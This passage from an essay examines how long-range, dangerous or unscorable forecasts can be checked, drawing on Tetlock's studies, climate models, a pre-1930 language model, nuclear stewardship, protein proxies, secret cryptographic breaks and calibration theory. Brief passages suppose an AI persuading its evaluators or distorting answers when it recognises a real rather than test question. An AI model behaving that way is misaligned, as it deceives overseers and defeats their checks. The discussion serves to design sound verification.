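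Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each round, they estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare and test a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters, and compared both groups with a baseline that assigned every case the actual frequency of change. This baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

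| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The specialists' error on nuclear weapons after 25 years was half that of the baseline. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later tested a weapon and 9% to the rest. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and after 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than the baseline.

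This is evidence that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but there isn't much of it. The nuclear result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Only four specialists took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the scores are weak evidence of how well people forecast faster-moving subjects such as technology.

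The researchers extended their error curves and estimated that the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century. But each curve is based on only three forecast lengths, and 50% is a poor forecast for rare events. Predicting no change for any country had an error score of 0.12 after 25 years, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Another of the 1997 questions shows how much luck can affect a forecasting record. The nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if anyone had. Because history happened only once, the scores can't show whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

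### Fifty years of climate projections

Climate scientists have a longer record, and they published the assumptions behind their projections. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 global temperature projections made between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures observed afterwards. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

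A projection can fail because the model has the physics wrong or because people emitted more or less than its makers assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, which is the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. They divided each model's warming by its assumed increase in forcing, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts:

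warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Suppose a climate model assumed that forcing would rise by 1.2 watts per square metre and projected 0.6°C of warming, but forcing rose by 0.8 watts per square metre and temperature by 0.4°C. The projected warming was 50% too high. But both pairs of figures imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling of CO2, so the model's physics was right and the whole error came from the assumed emissions.

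On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. The scenario assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the margin of error.

The comparison also found projections that were right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s warmed too much for a given forcing, probably because they left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors offset each other, so the projected temperatures were about right. Scoring only the temperatures would therefore have overstated the accuracy of the models' physics.

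These results are stronger because the models did not merely continue a known trend. Scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. However, the results cover only one quantity on one planet, and the margins of error for the most recent projections are wide enough that a mediocre model could pass.

The method is useful for predictions about plans because it can test a claim like "if emissions follow this path, temperatures will follow that one" even when emissions took a different path. But it requires a known and fairly simple link between cause and effect. It failed for a 1988 scenario in which forcing stopped rising after 2000, because actual forcing was too different. An AI that forecasts the effects of a law could state its assumptions in the same way, but nobody has a formula to correct its forecast for assumptions that turn out wrong.

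### A model whose knowledge ends in 1930

Archived forecasts cover only the questions people asked at the time, but a language model trained only on old text can answer new ones. If its training text ends in 1930, its forecast for 1955 is a 25-year forecast that anyone can score today using existing records. Astral Codex Ten calls an AI with no knowledge of modern events the dream set-up for testing long-term forecasts.

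In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest model trained on old text that they knew of (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

Levine and colleagues, who made the model, first measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to the model. Surprise is the logarithmic score, in base 2, of the probability that the model gives to a text, so a text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. They divided each score by the length of the text to make long and short descriptions comparable. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

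This test does not yet measure forecasting skill. The model may assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite launch because of its vocabulary, even if it would have rated such a launch likely. The test also includes only events that happened. To measure foresight, researchers would have to compare the probabilities the model assigns to rival outcomes, such as a Labour and a Conservative victory in the British election of 1945, or ask it for probabilities and compute Brier scores. They would also need questions that people were asking in 1930, because anyone writing questions today already knows what turned out to matter.

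Later knowledge got into the training text despite a filter designed to keep it out. An earlier version of talkie produced correct information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion-parameter model produces some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some old documents carry the wrong date, and others have introductions or footnotes that editors added decades later. AI tools that transcribe scanned pages can also insert modern facts into the text.

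Testing for such leakage is difficult with a weak model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar model and a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If the model can name an event from after its cutoff, later text has probably leaked in. The paper points out that this test works only if the model can also recall events from before the cutoff, because a model that recalls nothing would pass even if later text had leaked in.

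Conversations with talkie are even less reliable as evidence. One user asked whether a second world war was coming and got the reply that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*). Another got a prediction of a world war in 1936 (Futurism, *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*). Talkie also predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about half that time. Much of its training text is older than 1930, so its answers don't consistently match what a well-informed person of that year would have said.

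Larger models may allow better tests. Levine and colleagues planned a model at the level of GPT-3 for the summer of 2026, and they estimate that enough old text exists to train one that matches the original ChatGPT. As of early December, no larger talkie seems to be public, and nobody seems to have published Brier scores for talkie's forecasts. *Chronologic* (2026) gives talkie the best overall Brier score among the models it compares by the probabilities they assign to answers, but it tests how well models represent the past.

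Models with different cutoffs would let researchers repeat the test from several starting dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on old Polish text, lists a family of English models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could already test the oldest of these on predictions 25 years ahead. The paper also mentions Ranke-4B, a set of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, but these are less than a third of talkie's size.

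For now, we would learn little about today's best systems from either a good or a bad result. A good result might come from leakage, and a bad one might only reflect a small model and poor training text. Models trained on ordinary machine-read scans achieve just 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Testing a series of models of increasing size would be more informative. If larger models trained on the same text forecast 25 years ahead more accurately, that would be some reason to expect better forecasts from a modern system.

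### What forecasters missed about AI

Forecasters with excellent records can still go wrong when the pace of change shifts, as recent forecasts about AI show. Todd (2026) compares 18 months of these forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

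| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
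| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The Millennium Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. In September, AI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. The forecast covered only months, so the error wasn't due to the long wait that makes other forecasts hard.

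A single miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts treat the other misses as one large error rather than many separate ones, since AI's abilities tend to rise together, and expect forecasts to be about right again later. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something happened in the past and adjusts a little, works poorly for AI.

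Todd's explanation of his errors fits the second view better. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

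AI forecasters made the same mistake as people, even though the best of them now match top humans on ordinary questions. Telling them to assume rapid progress doesn't help. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow. Always predicting faster progress to correct for the past few years would also be risky, because it treats one surprising period as a permanent rule.

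### Scoring the milestones on the way

A forecast for 2050 often implies something about 2030, which people can check much sooner. Suppose one AI system gives a 60% chance of some disaster by 2050 and another gives 5%. The first also gives a 60% chance of a particular warning sign by 2030, and the second gives 20%. If the sign appears, someone who had trusted the two systems equally should favour the first by three to one. If it doesn't, the odds become two to one in favour of the second.

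The method fails when rival forecasts make the same short-term predictions. Sempere thinks this is true of some views about AI, which predict eventual disaster but nothing in the short term that their supporters would bet on. Tetlock's nuclear war forecasts have a similar problem. The specialists had the better record after 25 years, but they put the chance of nuclear war within a century at 40%, compared with 42% for the others, so knowing whom to trust hardly changes the estimate.

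Early milestones can also confirm the reasoning behind a forecast without confirming its date. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the computing power that human-level AI would need, and how fast available computing power was growing, to estimate when such AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions have held up, including the importance of computing power. But her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

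The simplest way to link short and long forecasts is to assume a constant risk. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in every five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk implies. With this calculation, five-year results can test a 25-year forecast, but only if the risk stays the same, and a new technology could change it.

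### Predicting what other experts will say

Another way to avoid the wait is to reward forecasters for predicting a judgment instead of an event. Open Philanthropy describes a version for questions too vague to score, such as whether a technology has proved itself. The organisers name a panel of judges in advance, and forecasters predict the panel's verdict. This makes the question precise, but forecasters must also predict whether the judges will still be available and how they will think.

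In reciprocal scoring, two groups of forecasters each predict the other's estimate of some distant event, so organisers can score both groups as soon as they have answered. If each group expects the other to study the evidence carefully, its best strategy is to do the same. But the scores measure agreement, not accuracy. In December 2024, someone who predicted that AI researchers would expect a major mathematical breakthrough in about 2054 would have scored almost perfectly, although the researchers were wrong by 28 years. Two copies of the same AI model would agree even more closely, but that would not show that they were right.

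Sempere suggests asking forecasters to predict what another group will say in a year, which at least rewards them for anticipating new evidence. If the later group is well calibrated, the average of the probabilities it might give equals the probability that a well-calibrated forecaster would give now. If the later group is biased, the method rewards forecasters for copying its bias. The method also takes more work to organise.

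Another problem is that the experts may read the AI's arguments during that year. A capable AI rewarded for matching their later opinion can then gain by persuading them, whether or not its forecast is right.

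## Dangerous predictions: substitutes and partial tests

Recording a forecast and waiting for the outcome adds almost no danger. For some predictions, however, the check itself can do harm. The experiment that would settle the question may cause the disaster it is about. Publishing the answer may give people a weapon. A text may manipulate whoever reads it, including the person judging it. Each of these dangers rules out a different check:

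| What is dangerous | Example | Check it rules out | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the decisive experiment | Creating an organism that might spread out of control | Full use | Old data, tests of parts, harmless substitutes |
| Publishing the answer | A method for breaking an encryption system | Open review | Private tests, a small trusted group |
| Reading the answer | A text written to manipulate its reader | Judgement by any person | Scoring by computer, trials of milder texts |

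### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

For more than three decades, the United States has judged its nuclear weapons without the decisive experiment, a full nuclear explosion. It carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992 and then stopped, but the directors of its weapons laboratories still report every year on whether the weapons would work. Their evidence comes from a programme called stockpile stewardship:

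- Technicians take some weapons apart every year and look for signs of ageing.
- Physicists test components separately. In some experiments, a metal that can't sustain a nuclear chain reaction replaces the plutonium. Others use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining reaction.
- Supercomputers simulate the whole explosion, and physicists compare the simulations with records of the old tests.
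- Analysts compare the margin by which each part should work with the uncertainty about that margin.

Comparing simulations with old tests is a backtest. Designers spent decades adjusting the simulations to match those same tests, so a good match is weaker evidence than it looks.

A car battery illustrates how engineers compare margins with uncertainties. Suppose the starter motor needs 300 amps and engineers predict that the battery will deliver 500. The margin, M, is 200 amps. The prediction could be wrong by 80 amps and the requirement by 60. If both errors reduce the margin, the total uncertainty, U, is 140 amps and M/U is about 1.4. If the errors are independent, engineers often combine them as √(80² + 60²) = 100 amps, so M/U is 2. A ratio well above 1 is reassuring, but the ratio depends on how people estimate and combine the uncertainties. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office,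 which audits US federal agencies, found that the weapons laboratories still differed over how to apply the method.

The ratio also can't include an effect nobody thought of. If cold weather halves the battery's output and the engineers forgot to account for that, the car won't start.

Some of the best public evidence on how well such methods predict comes from the National Ignition Facility in California, which is part of the stewardship programme. Its lasers compress a small capsule of fuel until the atoms fuse. Decades of experience with weapons did not enable scientists to predict how this different device would behave. Simulations had suggested that the fuel would ignite by 2012, but it did not ignite until December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

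The successful shot was easier to predict. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears et al., 2025) describes a machine-learning model that combined simulations with results from earlier shots and put the chance of ignition above 70% beforehand. One correct forecast is little evidence, but it suggests that simulations become much more reliable when researchers can correct them with very similar experiments.

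Critics of stewardship point to the weapon problems that nuclear tests used to reveal. In 1987 George Miller and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Congress that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, testing had also uncovered the problem. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, replied that most of the troubled designs had not been tested enough before they entered service. If he was right, the figures are weak evidence about designs that had been tested enough.

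A 2012 National Academies report concluded that the United States could maintain its existing nuclear weapons without nuclear tests if it kept funding the science. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, argued in 2024 that new weapons need real tests and not just computer models. Both arguments imply that confidence should fall as weapons move away from tested designs. Neither side can show how accurate the laboratories' yearly assessments are, because the United States has not run a full test since 1992, and a flaw common to every weapon of one type could go unnoticed.

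### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous proteins

AI tools can rewrite a protein's amino acid sequence and predict that the new version will do the same job. This worries companies that make DNA to order, because their safety software looks for sequences resembling known dangerous ones. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found gaps in this software using only computers, and helped its makers improve it. Nobody could directly test the prediction that the rewritten proteins would work without making something dangerous.

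Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) therefore used harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They had AI tools rewrite these proteins, recorded the computer's prediction of how well each version would work, then made the versions and measured their activity. The predictions were only a limited guide to which versions still worked. The tools of the time could not reliably keep a protein's function while changing it enough to escape the screening software.

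This experiment, at the contained or substitute level of exposure, tested something the computer study could only assume. The result is somewhat reassuring for now, but it applies only to tools from 2025 or earlier, and a low success rate still leaves some risk. The reassurance also depends on the tools doing no better on dangerous proteins than on harmless ones. Repeating the trial with many different harmless proteins would show how much the predictions' accuracy varies. If it varied widely, the average would be a poor guide to any particular dangerous protein.

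### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against creating one. They predicted that it could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, that few natural predators could keep it in check, and that it might spread and cause lethal infections. They thought the ability to build one was probably at least a decade away.

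Nobody should test this prediction by creating the organism. But the predicted disaster requires several things to be true, and researchers can check some of them separately. Chemists already make isolated mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce, and immunologists can measure whether immune cells respond to them. Researchers can also study how much predators limit the spread of ordinary bacteria.

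Such checks are better at refuting the warning than at confirming it. If the disaster requires four independent conditions, each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Confirming one raises that chance only to 51%, while refuting one reduces it to zero. In practice, a test of isolated molecules would rarely refute a condition completely, because an immune response in a dish might be too weak to stop an infection in an animal.

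No safe test could show how a complete mirror bacterium would behave in an animal or a forest. Other experiments, such as assembling more of a mirror cell's machinery, might answer useful questions but are dangerous because they would help someone build the whole organism. Some of this research could lead to new medicines, so scientists disagree about where to stop.

### Checking a secret method

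Breaking an encryption key made for a test harms nobody. The main danger is publishing the method, which could expose private data until everyone has replaced the vulnerable systems.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased AI models, reported them to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.

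A practical attack on public-key cryptography is easy to check without revealing how it works. The checker creates a new pair of keys, gives the public key to whoever claims to have the attack, and keeps the private key. If they can work out the private key, the attack works, because the chance of guessing it is negligible.

Many cryptographic weaknesses are not very practical to exploit. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and another on a version of the widely used cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover keys within hours. The AES attack was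 a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify such a result, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. This is a counterexample to Christiano's general rule that checking is much easier than producing.

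### Proof without disclosure

Sometimes a "zero-knowledge proof" can show that a claim is true without revealing why. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, used one for a new estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. They claimed that fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be enough, nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates. They withheld the design of the attack and proved something about its most expensive step:

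1. They fixed the secret design by publishing its digital fingerprint.
2. A public program used the design itself to generate about 9,000 random test inputs, so that the researchers couldn't simply pick easy ones.
3. The program checked that the design gave the right answers and counted the resources it used.
4. A cryptographic proof showed outsiders that the program had run correctly, without showing them the design.

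By the 3/n rule, 9,000 correct answers put the error rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That rate is low enough because the attack works even if this step occasionally fails. But the proof covers only this step, and the estimate that an attack could take about nine minutes also depends on calculations about the remaining steps and assumptions about a machine nobody has built.

The first version of the proof also had a flaw. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in the public program to produce a valid proof for a design that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations. The design actually used almost six million, along with steps that no quantum computer could perform. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Armstrong and O'Rourke's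 oracle is similarly vulnerable to flaws in its automatic scorer.

The secret didn't last either. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published a design that needs similar resources about two months later. He had worked out the main idea from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who found the original improvement, now thinks researchers should publish such results openly. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

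The first two of these objections also apply to the December announcement. Once the weaknesses are confirmed, every other laboratory knows there is something to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have not named any algorithms, which makes the search harder, but two companies finding weaknesses separately suggests that others could too.

### Relying on a small trusted group

The public can't test the December findings and has to rely on those who have seen more. They include the two companies, the US government and at least some large technology firms. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and that the matter was urgent, according to LBC's *'Do not ignore this'*.

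Several endorsements are stronger evidence if each person checked the result independently. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. His confirmation is good evidence that the discovery is real, because the NCSC has the expertise to judge it and would lose credibility if it were wrong. But outsiders can't tell how much of his confirmation is based on the agency's own analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit from appearing to have powerful models. However, they are also moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, which is expensive and so unlikely to be done just to support an empty claim.

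Adding reviewers makes a missed error less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 70% chance of spotting a mistake and a 2% chance of leaking the method. Three reviewers would catch 97% of mistakes, with a 6% chance of a leak. Ten would catch nearly all of them, but the chance of a leak would rise to 18%. A small group is therefore often enough if its members work independently. If they all trust the same faulty calculation, adding more reviewers only raises the risk of a leak.

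A standing group could do this work. In November 2026, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess possible breaks in encryption and advise on disclosing them. Its website did not explain how the group would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

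The group's first public assessment concerned a different discovery, a theoretical quantum attack on problems related to the newer encryption standards, which Anthropic published on 30 November. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of the group who works at IBM, explained that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Other experts can check that figure because the papers are public, but outsiders have no figure to check for the secret weaknesses.

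Confirming that a weakness is real also doesn't show how serious it is. The US National Security Agency (NSA) described the secret discoveries as part of a significant threat to sensitive information, but also signed a joint statement saying that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the security researcher Steve Povolny argues that the statements are about different questions. An attack may be impractical today, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once the attack improves. Verifying the mathematics doesn't show how soon that will happen, which requires a forecast of how technology will develop and who else will find the weakness.

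### When reading is the danger

A trusted group can review a code-breaking method and keep it secret. But a manipulative text manipulates its reviewers first, so their approval may show only that the manipulation worked. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by having a computer score answers that nobody reads. However, this method can't test a prediction that a message will persuade most of its readers, because there is no outcome to score until people read the message.

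Researchers can test less dangerous texts on volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. The study shows that researchers can measure persuasion in short conversations about ordinary politics, but it is weaker evidence about a much more capable system that adapts its arguments to one person over months.

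Language models can also simulate the readers, as GPT-4 did for the survey experiments, so that no person is exposed to the text. But people wrote the messages in those experiments. A text that exploits a weakness only humans have might not affect a simulated reader, and the test would then wrongly pass it as safe.

### From the stand-in to the real case

A stand-in is informative if the real case would behave the same way for the same reason, not just if the two look similar. For example, FourCastNet could learn about strong cyclones from strong cyclones in other oceans, but not from storms with equally low pressure and a different cause.

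People can measure how well a stand-in works if they have pairs of cases in which they know both results. Suppose each trial on a stand-in has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the true results for stand-ins and real cases differ by an amount that averages zero and has standard deviation τ. After n trials on one stand-in, the expected squared error in predicting the real case is

σ²/n + τ².

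If σ is 10 and τ is 5, the typical error falls from 11.2 after one trial to 5.1 after 100, and it can never fall below 5. More trials reduce only the first term. Estimating the second requires pairs, and these are scarcest where the danger is greatest:

| Stand-in | Real case | Pairs available |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations and component tests | Nuclear explosion | Many old tests, none since 1992 |
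| Cipher with fewer rounds | Full cipher | Older ciphers that cryptographers have fully broken |
| Harmless rewritten proteins | Dangerous rewritten proteins | Pairs of harmless proteins only |
| Isolated mirror-image molecules | Mirror bacterium | None |

For proteins, researchers can use one harmless protein to predict results for another and measure the errors. They must then assume that dangerous proteins differ from harmless ones no more than the harmless ones differ from each other. Even this test is impossible with mirror bacteria, so the argument depends on knowing how immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria.

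A stand-in can still be useful without pairs if people know which way it is likely to err. For example, a cipher with fewer rounds is normally easier to break than the full version, so if nobody can break the weak version, that is good evidence that the full version is secure. A successful attack on the weak version is much weaker evidence that the full version is insecure. Cryptographers have attacked shortened versions of AES for more than twenty years without publishing a practical attack on the full cipher.

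Harmless substitutes are less reliable for testing an AI's honesty. A protein behaves the same whether or not it is part of a test, but an AI may recognise a substitute question and answer it accurately while distorting its answer to the dangerous one. Researchers can make the two questions look more alike, for instance by removing details that reveal which one is real, but a system that can predict the dangerous case may also be able to recognise it.

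## Questions that cannot be scored: formal results and consistency checks

Some predictions cannot be checked in time, or at all. If people reject a plan, they never find out whether a forecast of its effects was right. A forecast for 2100 cannot be scored until after people have to decide whether to trust it. Trusting such forecasts because the forecaster has a good record assumes that skill on scored questions carries over to unscored ones.

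Random sampling can justify that assumption. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and its operators check 100 of them, picked at random afterward. If all 100 answers are right, the operators can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 1,000 are wrong. The AI can't take special care over the checked questions, because it doesn't know which they will be. But this reasoning covers only questions that had some chance of being checked. A question that nobody can score, such as what would happen under an option in a decision market that nobody will ever choose, had no such chance, so people need some other reason to trust the answer.

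### Calibrated forecasts that contain no information

A good calibration record is a weak reason to trust a forecaster. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a town where wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated there, even though she has not noticed the pattern. She would be just as well calibrated anywhere that it rains half the time.

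The average Brier score is the sum of two parts, as Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, explain. To get the calibration part, take the squared difference between each stated probability and how often it rained on the days with that forecast, and average it over all days. The refinement part measures how much the weather still varies among days with the same forecast. For both parts, lower is better. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, add a third forecaster, who has noticed the pattern but is too cautious:

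| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% on wet days, 10% on dry days | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Of the three forecasters, only the third is not perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

### Passing a test by tossing coins

A forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing how often it rains. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives less than a 50% chance of rain and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster is then badly miscalibrated, because it always rains after her low forecasts and never after her high ones. But if she chooses her forecasts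 partly at random, she can make her calibration error as small as she likes in the long run, whatever the weather does. This holds even if Nature reacts to all her earlier forecasts, as long as it chooses today's weather before she draws today's forecast.

An example shows why randomness helps. Suppose it has rained on 45% of the days when the forecaster said 40%, and on 45% of the days when she said 50%. Her 40% forecasts have been too low and her 50% forecasts too high. Using only this record, she tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50% for today. If it rains, her record improves if she said 50% and gets worse if she said 40%. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. Either way, the expected gain and the expected loss nearly cancel, so her errors can't build up, whatever the weather.

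Scoring some days separately makes the test harder but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two dry days always follow two wet ones and the pattern repeats. A constant 50% forecast is calibrated overall, but scoring only the days that follow two dry days would show that it is wrong on them. Foster and Vohra's 2011 review describes a proof that a randomising forecaster can eventually pass every test of this kind that a computer could apply, all at once.

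In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to every test with two properties that are hard to give up. The test must reach a verdict after a fixed number of days, and it must be likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Suppose it passes such a forecaster at least 95% of the time. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a game in which Nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks the forecasts. She wins if she passes the test, and both may choose at random.
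2. If Nature had to announce its method first, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain for each day and report it. She would then pass at least 95% of the time.
3. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, a player in such a game can guarantee the same chance of winning whether she announces her method first or second.
4. The forecaster therefore has a random method that passes at least 95% of the time even if she commits to it first, knowing nothing about the weather.

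Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of tests she knows about. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) note that these proofs show such a method exists but don't explain how to construct it. For ordinary calibration, however, simple methods like the coin toss above are enough.

Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't establish that one forecaster is right. A tester can't tell from a Brier score of 0.21 alone whether a forecaster did well, because that depends on how predictable the events were. It is the best possible score if each event really had a 70% chance, but a poor one if a better-informed forecaster could have predicted most of them correctly.

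### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Later researchers avoided Sandroni's theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory in advance, giving a probability for every day after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The true theory passes the test with probability one, and every random method of producing theories is certain to fail on some sequences of weather.

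It would be odd to ask this of a human expert, but operators could come closer to it with an AI by freezing a copy and asking what it would predict after various invented histories. The guarantee is limited, though, because for any finite list of ways the weather might arise, an ignorant forecaster can still arrange to pass with high probability under all of them. The basic test also needs an infinitely long record. A related test can fail a forecaster after finitely many days, but according to Foster and Vohra this can take extremely long.

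The tester can also assume that the order of outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias nobody knows. Under this assumption, Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that uses only the forecasts made along the way and that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. The test also requires unlimited data, and they show that neither the assumption nor the data is enough alone.

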